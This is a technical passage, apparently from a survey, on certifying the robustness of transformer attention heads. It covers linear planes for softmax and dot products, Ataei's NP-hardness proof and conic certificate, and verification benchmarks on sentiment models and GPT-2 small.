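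Wei and colleagues tested softmax bounds both on the output probabilities of ensembles and inside attention, so the two uses can be roughly compared. For the ensembles, replacing the composed lines with the best curved bounds lowered the bound on the score by 1% to 6%, including on a larger MNIST ensemble. On MNIST, where attack results are available, this closed 4% to 22% of the gap between the bound and the attack result. Inside attention, the same family of bounds raised the certified share from 30.0% to 71.6% on one MNIST network, but by at most 2.2 percentage points on the sentiment model.

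These figures measure different things. A small improvement in a margin can move many images past the certification threshold, while an average score changes only in proportion to the bounds. In the ensemble experiments, the convex program also supplemented the composed lines with the constant bounds and the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. The attention verifier could use only one upper and one lower line for each softmax output, so a poor upper line weakened its results more. An error in an attention weight also passes through later layers, whereas only the score follows the output softmax.

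## The products of queries, keys and values around the softmax

The exact softmax bound is computed from score intervals, so its tightness is limited by theirs. The width of those intervals depends on how the verifier bounds the dot product of query and key. Bounding the later product of attention weights and values adds more error. Chords and tangents bound functions of one variable, so both products need a different kind of bound.

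### How a dot product widens the scores

Suppose the query and key have length $d_k = 64$, and every entry of both vectors lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $0 \le \epsilon \le 1$. Each product of two entries then lies between $(1-\epsilon)^2$ and $(1+\epsilon)^2$, an interval of width $4\epsilon$. Adding 64 such products and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a score interval of width $32\epsilon$. This width is 1.6 if the entries can vary by 5% in either direction, and 3.2 if they can vary by 10%.

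The gap between the exponential and its chord grows faster than this. At its largest, it is 35% of the exponential's value at the unperturbed score for a 5% change, and 182% for a 10% change.

In a real network, the entries all depend on the same tokens, so the true range of the score is usually narrower. Linear bound propagation can keep some of this dependence if it has linear bounds for each product.

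When the query is fixed, the score is a linear function of the key and needs no relaxation. This happens in the first layer if the perturbed word does not supply the query. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that perturbing one token changes every position from the second layer onwards, so the query is rarely fixed in later layers.

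### Four planes around a product

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ is negative, so their product isn't either. Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ gives a lower plane for $xy$, and the other three corners of the box give one more lower plane and two upper planes:

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$
$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

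These are the McCormick planes. The gap between $xy$ and the first lower plane is $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$. It is zero along two edges of the box and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals the product of the two interval widths.

Shi and colleagues use the first plane in each row. They prove that no sound plane has a smaller average gap over the box. There is a short way to see this for the lower plane. Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the midpoints of the intervals and $r_x$ and $r_y$ their half-widths. The average height of a plane over the box is its height at the centre, which is also the average of its heights at the corners $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$. A sound lower plane cannot exceed $xy$ at those corners, so its average height is at most

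$$\tfrac12\,(l_x u_y + u_x l_y) = m_x m_y - r_x r_y.$$

The average of $xy$ is $m_x m_y$, so the average gap between $xy$ and a lower plane is at least $r_x r_y$. Both lower McCormick planes attain this minimum. Shi and colleagues noticed the tie and kept the first plane.

### From 64 products to one exponential

A verifier bounds a score by adding the planes for all $d_k$ products. If every query entry has half-width $r_q$ and every key entry $r_k$, the summed lower plane is on average

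$$\frac{d_k\, r_q r_k}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sqrt{d_k}\; r_q r_k$$

below the true score, which is $8\,r_q r_k$ for $d_k = 64$. The individual gaps are never negative, so they can't cancel when the verifier adds them.

An additive error in a score becomes a multiplicative error in its exponential. When the entries' intervals have half-widths of 0.05, the average error in the score is 0.02, which changes the exponential by 2%. With half-widths of 0.3, the average error is 0.72, and a score that is too high by this amount roughly doubles the exponential. The planes are therefore quite accurate for small perturbations in the first layer, but much less accurate in later layers, where the intervals are wider.

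### Attention weights times values

The same planes bound each product $a_j v_j$ of an attention weight and an entry of a value vector. If $a_j$ is at least $a_j^-$ and $v_j$ is at least $v_j^-$, the lower plane's gap is $(a_j - a_j^-)(v_j - v_j^-)$. This gap is zero when the values are fixed, and the only remaining error then comes from the bounds on the weights.

The total gap stays bounded as keys are added. Ataei proves that if no score interval is wider than $\Delta$, the widths of all the weight intervals add up to at most $e^{\Delta} - e^{-\Delta}$ for any number of keys. This is because each weight stays within a factor $e^{\Delta}$ of its value at the midpoint scores, and those midpoint weights sum to 1. The total gap of the lower planes is therefore at most $e^{\Delta} - e^{-\Delta}$ times the width of the widest value interval.

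Errors in the weights also pass through to the output, multiplied by the size of the values. A verifier can reduce this error by subtracting a constant $c$ from every value and adding it back at the end:

$$\sum_j a_j v_j = c + \sum_j a_j (v_j - c),$$

which holds because the weights sum to 1. In the three-key example, suppose every value lies in $[4.9, 5.1]$. Multiplying the weight and value intervals and adding the results bounds the output between 0.93 and 12.0. With $c = 5$, the same calculation gives 4.76 to 5.24, while the true range is 4.9 to 5.1.

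### Planes with an adjustable slope

The plane with the smallest average gap doesn't always give the best final bound, just as the tangent of smallest area didn't for the exponential. For $x$ and $y$ in $[-1, 1]$, the first lower plane is $-1 - x - y$, which falls to $-3$ at $(1, 1)$, although $xy$ never falls below $-1$. The constant plane $-1$ has the same average gap and gives the exact minimum. But for $xy + x + y$, the first plane gives the exact minimum of $-1$, and the constant plane gives $-3$.

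Huang and colleagues therefore let the verifier choose from a family of planes for each product. They construct two such families. Both are easier to compare in the scaled variables $\xi = (x - m_x)/r_x$ and $\eta = (y - m_y)/r_y$, which range over $[-1, 1]$. Let $A$ be the plane $m_y x + m_x y - m_x m_y$. Then

$$xy = A + r_x r_y\, \xi\eta.$$

One family interpolates between the two lower McCormick planes:

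$$A - r_x r_y\left(1 - \alpha(\xi + \eta)\right), \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The values $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$ give the McCormick planes. Every plane in between is a weighted average of these two sound lower bounds, so it is also sound and has the same average gap of $r_x r_y$. By the argument about corners, the family contains every plane with this smallest average gap, because such a plane must touch $xy$ at both $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$, which leaves only one slope free.

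The other family consists of tangent planes to a quadratic lower bound,

$$A - r_x r_y\left(1 - \tfrac12(\xi + \eta)^2\right).$$

The quadratic lower bound has a gap of $r_x r_y\left(1 - \tfrac12(\xi^2 + \eta^2)\right)$, which is nonnegative on the box and zero at its four corners. The quadratic is convex, so its tangent planes lie below it and are also sound lower bounds. Huang and colleagues prove that no convex quadratic lower bound has a smaller average gap. A concave quadratic gives the upper bounds in the same way.

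| Lower bound for $xy$ | Average gap, in units of $r_x r_y$ | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| One McCormick plane | 1 | 4 |
| Interpolated plane with $\alpha = 0$ | 1 | 2 |
| Convex quadratic | 2/3 | 1 |
| Higher of the two McCormick planes at each point | 1/3 | 1 |

The quadratic is tighter than any single plane, but its tangent planes are not. The tangent plane at a point where $\xi + \eta = t$ is

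$$A - r_x r_y\left(1 + \tfrac12 t^2 - t(\xi + \eta)\right).$$

For $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, this plane is parallel to the interpolated plane with $\alpha = t$ and lower by $\tfrac12 t^2 r_x r_y$. For $t > 1$, it never exceeds the McCormick plane with $\alpha = 1$ on the box, and for $t < -1$, it never exceeds the one with $\alpha = -1$. The interpolated planes are therefore always at least as good for a single product.

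Huang and colleagues choose the parameters by gradient descent, as in α-CROWN. A sigmoid keeps each parameter in its allowed range, so every step gives a sound bound. The search can raise the lower bound on the margin or narrow the intervals of a particular layer. For the interpolated family, the search starts near $\alpha = -0.96$, close to the planes of Shi and colleagues.

They repeated the Yelp and SST sentiment experiments on models with one to three attention layers, perturbing one word at a time. The table shows the certified radius in Euclidean distance, averaged over 60 sentence positions for Yelp and 50 for SST.

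| Dataset | Layers | Shi and colleagues | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

The interpolated planes did best on average in every row, as the comparison of the two families suggests. They increased the average radius by 0.3% to 10% across all three distance measures. The tangent planes did better on some sentences, probably because the search is not convex and can stop at poor parameters.

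According to the paper's introduction, the new bounds verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. The experiments support a weaker claim, that the new bounds certified a larger radius than the old ones in more than 85% of cases. On a three-layer model, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds, compared with up to 21 seconds for the fixed planes.

In a separate test on the three-layer models, they fixed the perturbation at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, larger than either model's average certified radius, and compared the interval widths at each dot product. The optimised planes gave narrower intervals, and their advantage increased with depth.

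### A ReLU that joins two planes

The last row of the table of gaps suggests using both lower planes and keeping the higher one at each point. Liu and colleagues start from this bound in their verifier, BuFFeT. It is not linear, and carrying both planes through every layer would make their number grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead write the maximum with a ReLU. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two lower planes, then

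$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1).$$

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \beta z$ for every $z$, so

$$xy \;\ge\; L_1 + \beta\,(L_2 - L_1) = (1-\beta)\,L_1 + \beta L_2.$$

For the upper bound, the verifier takes the minimum of the two upper planes, which equals $U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2)$, and relaxes the ReLU in the same way. Setting $\alpha = 2\beta - 1$ turns these planes into the interpolated planes of Huang and colleagues, so the two papers use the same family, with different methods for choosing the parameter.

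Liu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing $\beta$. Their fast version uses DeepPoly's rule for ReLU networks, which sets $\beta = 1$ if the ReLU's input can go further above zero than below it, and $\beta = 0$ if it can go further below. Over the whole box, the input is $2r_x r_y(\xi + \eta)$, which always ranges from $-4r_x r_y$ to $4r_x r_y$, so the rule always ties when the range comes from the paper's interval formula. The rule can select one plane over the other only if the verifier computes a narrower range for the input, for example from linear bounds in terms of the perturbed word. The measured improvements of this version must come from such a range or from how the program breaks ties.

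The slower version optimises every $\beta$ with Adam, a standard gradient method for training networks, and stops once the lower bound on the margin is positive. Liu and colleagues compared both versions with the fixed planes on ten sentiment models, with 140 single-word problems for each. Eight were transformers with one to six layers, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers.

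With one layer, all three methods certified similar radii. With six layers, the rule certified up to 1.8 times the baseline's radius and the optimised version up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the improvement reached a factor of about 2.7. These factors are the largest for individual problems, so they aren't comparable with the average gains that Huang and colleagues report. The rule did worse than the baseline on a few problems, and the optimised version did worse on one.

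Optimisation makes the verifier much slower. The table gives the average time in seconds on SST.

| Model | Fixed planes | Rule | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

Part of this time may be avoidable, because the search starts from random parameters. On one Yelp problem, it needed about 600 steps to do better than the fixed planes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the baseline's planes instead, which is close to what Huang and colleagues do.

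### Why a varying query makes the exact problem hard

Better planes reduce the error of each product, but Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case of an attention head is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every head unless P = NP. This holds even for two tokens, each varying in a box, with fixed values.

The reduction starts from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Give every vertex a number $h_i$, equal to 1 or $-1$ depending on its group. For each edge, build two rows of a matrix $Q$, one with $1$ at one endpoint and $-1$ at the other, and one with the signs exchanged. Each row of $Qh$ is then $\pm 2$ if the edge runs between the groups and 0 if it doesn't. Choosing a vector $g$ of signs to match gives

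$$\max_{g,\,h}\; g^\top Q h = 4 \times \text{(size of the maximum cut)}.$$

The maximum is the same if the entries of $g$ and $h$ may take any value in $[-1, 1]$, because the expression is linear in each entry.

Ataei puts $g$ into the token that supplies the query and $h$ into the other token. The weight matrices give the other token the score $s_1 = g^\top Q h / T$, where $T$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $Q$, and give the query token the score 0. The other token has value 1 and the query token has value 0, so the head outputs $1/(1 + e^{-s_1})$, which increases with $s_1$. The maximum output therefore determines the size of the maximum cut.

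For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, so the maximum of $g^\top Q h$ is 8. With $T = 12$, the largest output is $1/(1 + e^{-8/12}) \approx 0.661$. A verifier that bounds each product by its own plane can't prove an upper bound below 0.731, because every sound upper plane for $xy$ on $[-1,1]^2$ has height at least 1 at the centre, so the bound on the score is at least 1 there.

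Approximate answers are also hard to compute. Ataei replaces the divisor $T$ with an estimate of the largest $g^\top Q h$. This estimate comes from a semidefinite program, a kind of convex program, and is accurate to within a factor of 1.785. The score then ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. An algorithm that always bounded the output with an error of at most 1/200 of its range would determine the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038. Earlier work had shown that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor below $17/16 = 1.0625$ unless P = NP.

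Ataei adds a stronger statement that assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, a hypothesis about which problems are hard to approximate. Under that conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the largest $g^\top Q h$ within any factor below Grothendieck's constant, which is between 1.676 and 1.783. Ataei treats the conjecture as unproved, but Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of it that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. With that proof, assuming only that P and NP differ, no efficient method estimates the largest score better in the worst case than the semidefinite program does.

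These proofs rely on the corners of the boxes to encode the possible cuts. If the two tokens vary in Euclidean balls centred at zero and the values are fixed, the largest score is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary, so the hardness results don't cover the Euclidean perturbations in the sentiment experiments.

### The exact answer for a fixed query

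With a fixed query, each score depends only on its own key's token. Ataei shows that the exact worst case is then easy to compute, even when the values vary with the same tokens. Let $c_j$ be the contribution of value $j$ to the margin, as in Vertex-CROWN, but now varying with the token. The head's contribution can fall below a number $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(c_j - \lambda)$$

can be negative. If the tokens vary independently, the smallest value of this sum is the sum of the smallest values of its terms:

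$$H(\lambda) = \sum_j \min\; e^{s_j}(c_j - \lambda).$$

$H$ decreases as $\lambda$ increases and is zero at the exact minimum, so a verifier can find the minimum by bisection. Any $\lambda$ with $H(\lambda) \ge 0$ is a sound lower bound, even if the search stops early.

The earlier example in which Vertex-CROWN was loose shows the method at work. One key had score $x$ and contribution $x - 2$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, and the other had score and contribution 0. For $\lambda = -1$,

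$$H(-1) = 1 + \min_x\; e^x (x - 1) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

with the minimum at $x = 0$. The exact answer is therefore $-1$, where Vertex-CROWN gave $-2.19$. The calculation also finds the input that attains the minimum.

Each term is easy to minimise because it depends on only two numbers per token, the token's score and its contribution. When the token varies in a box, the possible pairs of these numbers form a polygon, and the verifier has to check only its corners and edges. When the token varies in an ellipsoid, the pairs fill an ellipse, and the verifier has to check at most five points on its boundary.

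The method also covers lists of allowed words, even if the query word can change. The verifier solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate at the query position and keeps the worst result. For twelve words with four synonyms each, it computes only 280 scores for a head in the first layer, although there are 244 million versions of the sentence. In later layers the tokens depend on one another, so treating them as independent gives a bound that is still sound but no longer exact.

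### Softmax or dot product

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute avoidable looseness in existing verifiers to relaxing softmax without regard to how the network uses the result. Ataei writes that certification is difficult because a varying query interacts with the keys, and not because of the softmax. These claims are compatible, since the first is about where current bounds lose precision and the second is about which part of the problem takes a lot of computation to solve exactly.

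The two papers agree on the mathematics. Ataei restates the sorting method for score boxes and uses it as evidence that softmax is easy. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that improving on their bound requires information about how scores vary together or with the values. The error from relaxing softmax over a score box is avoidable because computing the exact bound takes little work.

Depending on the head, the difficulty can lie entirely in the dot product or entirely in the softmax. In Ataei's hard example it lies in the dot product, because Vertex-Softmax would give the exact answer if it received the exact score interval. When the query and values are fixed and the keys vary independently in boxes, the scores fill their box exactly. A verifier then loses precision only in the softmax, and Vertex-Softmax removes that loss.

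Heads in trained networks fall between these extremes, and the measurements don't consistently favour either. Exact softmax bounds greatly raised the certified share on some small MNIST classifiers, but on synthetic attention problems they left most of the gap to the best attack. On three-layer sentiment models, better planes for the products increased the average Euclidean radius by 3% on SST and 9% on Yelp. GaLileo's softmax planes increased it by 3% and 32% on models of the same depth, although those radii still need recomputing with sound slopes. Huang and colleagues note that their planes could be combined with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, but did not test this.

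NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, and Ataei's instances encode graphs in their weight matrices, so the result doesn't show that trained heads are equally difficult. The limit on approximation requires a score that can vary by more than 1, so it doesn't apply to small perturbations. For narrower score ranges, Ataei's conic certificate has a guaranteed accuracy, even when the query varies.

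## What relaxing one operation at a time costs, and how to recover it

Ataei's conic certificate gets its accuracy guarantee from bounding a whole attention head at once. Linear bound propagation bounds each exponential, product and reciprocal separately, then adds the results. The separate worst cases may occur at different inputs, and Ataei proves that better slopes can't remove the resulting looseness.

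### Opposite corners of a box

Suppose a network computes $x^2 + y^2$, where the perturbation $(x, y)$ lies in the unit disc. The true maximum is 1. A verifier that bounds each square separately needs a line that lies above $x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$. The line must be at least 1 at both endpoints, and its value at $x = 0$ is the average of its endpoint values, so it is at least 1 there too. The same holds for $y^2$. The two lines therefore add up to at least 2 at the origin, so the verifier can't prove an upper bound below 2.

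Ataei's proof applies this argument to every operation in a network. Suppose each operation's inputs vary in a box centred on their unperturbed values. Multiply the operation by its coefficient in the final output, subtract its linear approximation at the centre, and call the rest $r_o$, which is zero at the centre. An upper plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at any two opposite corners $p$ and $p'$. The unperturbed input puts every operation at the centre of its box at the same time, so the heights add up, and the verifier's upper bound $U$ satisfies

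$$U \;\ge\; \sum_o \max\left\{0,\; \max_{p,\,p'}\; \tfrac12\left[r_o(p) + r_o(p')\right]\right\}.$$

For the exponential on $[-1, 1]$ with coefficient 1, the term in the sum is 0.543, the height of the chord above the curve at zero. For a product $xy$, the term is the product of the half-widths of the intervals for $x$ and $y$.

The result concerns functions whose value and slope are both zero at the unperturbed input. One example is the error of a linear approximation to part of a network, which a verifier has to bound when it follows a computation through several layers.

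### A trace in place of an eigenvalue

The loss has a simple formula when the perturbation $\delta$ lies in a ball of radius $\rho$ and each operation contributes $\tfrac12\kappa_o (g_o\cdot\delta)^2$ with $\kappa_o \ge 0$. Here $g_o$ is the direction in which the operation's input changes fastest. Collect the terms in the matrix $Q = \sum_o \kappa_o\, g_o g_o^\top$. Then

$$\text{true maximum} = \tfrac12\rho^2\,\lambda_{\max}(Q), \qquad U \ge \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q,$$

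where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,Q$, is the sum of all eigenvalues. The perturbation can point in only one direction, so the true maximum involves only the largest eigenvalue. The separate bounds let each operation have its own worst direction.

For example, add $\tfrac12(x+y)^2$ to the two squares above. The matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

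with eigenvalues 4 and 2. The true maximum is 2, at $x = y = 1/\sqrt2$, and no bound built from separate lines can be below 3.

The effective rank of $Q$ is its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue. If every operation responds to the same direction, the effective rank is 1, and relaxing the operations separately causes no loss of this kind. Layer normalization is close to the other extreme, because it computes a variance by squaring each coordinate's deviation from the mean. With the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small, bounding each square separately overstates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of 767.

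The shape of the perturbation set also affects how much precision is lost by bounding terms separately. On the square $[-1, 1]^2$, the function $x^2 + y^2$ reaches 2, so bounding each square separately loses nothing. But $(x+y)^2 + (x-y)^2$ never exceeds 4 there, and separate bounds give at least 8.

### Why better slopes leave the leading term

Tilting a line about the centre of its interval doesn't change its height there. The lower limit on $U$ therefore holds for every choice of slopes, including those that α-CROWN finds by gradient steps. In a multi-layer network, the slopes in later layers also change the coefficients of earlier operations, so optimising the slopes has some effect. However, Ataei shows that the leading term stays the same if the slopes approach the true derivatives as the perturbation shrinks.

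This is consistent with the earlier two-step network, where a better tangent point made the upper bound exact. The exponential had a negative coefficient in that network, so the upper bound used a tangent. A tangent at the unperturbed input equals the exponential there, so the operation adds zero to the sum. The loss comes from chords and from the planes that bound products.

Ataei tested the prediction on GPT-2 small by perturbing one token at the input of a block, which consists of an attention layer and a small feed-forward network. The quantity to bound was the error of a linear approximation to the block, measured in the direction to which a head in the next block was most sensitive. In 132 cases, the sum of separate maxima was 33 to 722 times the joint maximum, with a median of 140. At the two smaller of the three radii, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum, and its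 looseness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the prediction.

The effective rank accounts for a factor of about 11 in the median case. A further factor of about 14 comes from bounding operations separately, which prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling and allows the two inputs of a product to reach their extremes independently. When softmax counts as a single operation, the feed-forward activation and the products of attention weights and values make up 79% to 92% of the sum. A tighter softmax bound alone would therefore recover little of the loss in these blocks.

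### One relaxation for a whole head

The conic certificate replaces the separate bounds on a head with one convex program. For the softmax, it uses the logarithm of each weight, $t_j = s_j - \tau$, where $\tau$ stands for the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The true weights satisfy $a_j = e^{t_j}$, and the program requires

$$e^{t_j} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; c_j(t_j), \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1,$$

where $c_j$ is the chord of the exponential on the interval for $t_j$. The left inequality describes a convex region called an exponential cone, which the solver handles exactly, so the only error here is the chord gap $D$ derived earlier.

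The products need a different device. List all the token changes and all the attention weights in one vector $\xi$, and form the moment matrix

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a real input, $Y = \xi\xi^\top$, so $Y$ contains every product of two entries of $\xi$. The scores involve products of query and key changes, and the output involves products of weights and token changes. Both are linear in the entries of $X$. The equation $Y = \xi\xi^\top$ is not convex, so the program requires only that $X$ has no negative eigenvalues and that its entries satisfy known limits on the tokens and weights.

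With this condition, the program recovers the joint maximum in the disc example. It replaces $x^2$ and $y^2$ with two diagonal entries of $Y$, and the disc limits their sum to 1. The program therefore gives the exact bounds of 1 for $x^2 + y^2$ and 2 for $x^2 + y^2 + \tfrac12(x+y)^2$.

The limits on the attention weights need similar care. If a weight lies between $a_j^-$ and $a_j^+$, then $(a_j - a_j^-)(a_j^+ - a_j)$ is never negative, and the program includes this inequality, written in terms of $X$. On small synthetic heads, Ataei replaced it with a weaker limit that ignores the interval. The gap then shrank roughly in proportion to the radius, whereas the full program's gap shrank with its square.

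### A gap that shrinks with the square of the radius

Ataei proves that the gap of the full program is at most

$$K + \eta R + \tfrac12\sum_j (a_j^+ - a_j^-)\,\nu_j.$$

The term $K$ measures the chord error, weighted by the values of the keys. In the next term, $\eta$ bounds the part of a score that comes from multiplying a query change by a key change, and $R$ is half the spread of the values. The last term multiplies the uncertainty of each weight by $\nu_j$, the furthest the corresponding value can move. All three terms shrink with the square of the perturbation radius $\rho$, because the chord gap on a short interval is proportional to the square of the interval's width, and the other two terms are products of two small changes.

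The output changes in proportion to $\rho$, so the overestimate becomes negligible relative to that change as $\rho$ shrinks. Halving the overestimate requires reducing the radius by a factor of $\sqrt2$, compared with a factor of 2 for a first-order method such as interval arithmetic. The constants do not depend explicitly on the number of keys. Ataei also constructs a two-key head on which the overestimate is proportional to $\rho^2$, so no analysis could prove a higher order for this program.

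Chord error on a key with a low value can't raise an upper bound on the output. Let $d_j = a_j - e^{t_j}$ be the excess weight that the chord allows key $j$, let $h_j$ be the key's value in the measured direction, and let $\bar h$ be the average value under the true softmax of the $t_j$. Then the relaxed output exceeds $\bar h$ by exactly

$$\sum_j d_j\,(h_j - \bar h).$$

Suppose two keys have values 10 and 0, and $e^{t_j} = 0.45$ for both. The true softmax gives each key a weight of one half, so the output is 5. The relaxation leaves 0.1 of the weight unassigned. Assigning it to the key with value 10 raises the output to 5.5, and assigning it to the other key lowers the output to 4.5.

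In trained heads, most of the chord error is on keys with little attention and low values. Across 6,442 GPT-2 cases, the certificate's gap had a rank correlation of 0.76 with total chord error and 0.91 with chord error weighted by value.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Ataei tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five ordinary sentences. In the main comparison, the head computes its output at the fifth token from the first five tokens. Each token vector varies within a ball around its actual value after layer normalization, with a radius proportional to the vector's length. The certificate bounds the head's output in the direction of its unperturbed output.

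The table gives the median gap as a fraction of the output's actual range, so a gap of 1 means the bound overshoots by the whole range. Each row covers 720 cases. The quick certificate is a simpler method of Ataei's that gives each key its highest possible value and then finds the worst weights within their limits. CROWN and α-CROWN use the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, as implemented in auto_LiRPA.

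| Query | Radius relative to token length | Interval bounds | CROWN | α-CROWN | Quick certificate | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 0.005 | 7.4 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.181 | 0.010 |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Fixed | 0.02 | 16.8 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.215 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.001 | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
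| Varying | 0.002 | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.213 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 0.005 | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.01 | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 cases. With a fixed query, CROWN's gap was typically about 4.5 times the conic certificate's at every radius. With a varying query, the typical ratio grew from 7.8 at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. This growth fits the explanation that the looseness comes from taking worst cases separately, since a varying query adds many products. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply because a head's output also has a linear part, and Ataei presents the connection as an interpretation.

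CROWN's gap also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, with a fitted exponent of 2.11 for a fixed query and 2.39 for a varying one, though no theorem guarantees this rate for CROWN. On these heads, both methods therefore improve at a similar rate as the perturbation shrinks, and the conic certificate's advantages are a smaller constant factor and a proven rate.

Optimising the slopes further made almost no difference. Ataei ran α-CROWN on one input sentence for 20 to 500 iterations with two step sizes, and the median ratio of α-CROWN's gap to the conic certificate's gap changed by less than 0.1%.

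CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The conic certificate took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one. The exact method from the previous section took a median of 0.13 seconds with a fixed query, so the conic certificate is useful mainly when the query varies. Its running time also grows quickly with context length, to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. Ataei proposes a smaller program, with one matrix per key, whose size grows linearly with the number of keys. The same proof applies to it, but its accuracy is untested.

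The certificate is accurate only for very small changes. At a radius of 0.1% of the token's length, it came within 10% of the output's range in every case. At 2%, on heads that read from five, nine or thirteen tokens, it did so in only 24% of cases. GPT-2's attention is very sensitive to its inputs. With a varying query and a radius of 1%, the certified upper bound on the most uncertain weight was typically about 14 times the lower bound.

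These results also cover only single heads, and no experiment certifies a prediction of the whole model. The perturbation applies to the vectors that a head takes as input, after layer normalization. The head's output is added directly to the running total that later layers take as input, so the certificate bounds the head's direct contribution. Its effects through later attention and feed-forward layers need other bounds, and linear bound propagation already handles complete networks.

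### Making the solver's answer safe

A numerical solver only approximates the maximum of a convex program, and its value may be too low. In a preliminary run on synthetic heads, some permitted point attained a higher value than the solver returned in 230 of 60,154 programs, by up to 0.00066, so a certificate based on the solver's values would have been unsound.

Ataei corrects this with duality. Suppose the problem is to maximise $x$ subject to $3x \le 1$, and $x$ is known to lie in $[0, 1]$. For any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the quantity $\lambda(1 - 3x)$ is never negative at a permitted point, so adding it to $x$ gives an upper bound. The ideal multiplier is $1/3$, which removes $x$ and gives the exact answer $1/3$. If the solver returns 0.333, the calculation gives

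$$x \;\le\; x + 0.333\,(1 - 3x) \;=\; 0.333 + 0.001x \;\le\; 0.334.$$

The constant 0.333 is slightly below the true maximum. The leftover term $0.001x$ makes up the difference, because the known range of $x$ limits the term to at most 0.001.

The same step works for the conic program with any multipliers of the right sign. Known limits bound the leftover terms in the ordinary variables, and a largest eigenvalue bounds those in the moment matrix. On GPT-2, the correction added a median of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to the solver's bound. It also let the solver stop at a looser tolerance, which made it five times faster.

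Ataei adds a further allowance for rounding errors in this final calculation and widens the score intervals slightly to cover the solver's tolerance. Ataei acknowledges that the allowance is generous but doesn't give a proof in the sense of interval arithmetic. A strictly rigorous version would need outward rounding throughout.

### How splitting recovers part of the loss

A verifier can also keep bounding each operation separately, but over smaller intervals. For the exponential, splitting $[-1, 1]$ at 0 reduces the largest gap between the function and its chord from 0.558 to 0.078 on $[-1, 0]$ and 0.212 on $[0, 1]$.

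Splitting weakens the argument about opposite corners, because the unperturbed input is no longer at the centre of every piece. If we cut both intervals at zero in the earlier example of $x^2 + y^2$ on the unit disc, the chords in the quarter where $x$ and $y$ are positive give $x^2 \le x$ and $y^2 \le y$, and $x + y$ is at most $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. By symmetry, the bound over the whole disc falls from 2 to about 1.41.

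Cutting intervals quickly produces too many pieces. With ten coordinates in a unit ball, cutting each interval once produces $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ pieces, yet it only lowers the bound on the sum of squares from 10 to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, while the true maximum is 1. A practical verifier has to choose the few cuts that most improve the final bound.

Branch-and-bound makes these choices one at a time. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier splits one interval in two and bounds the margin on each part. It discards every part with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others. If no part remains, the property holds on the whole perturbation set.

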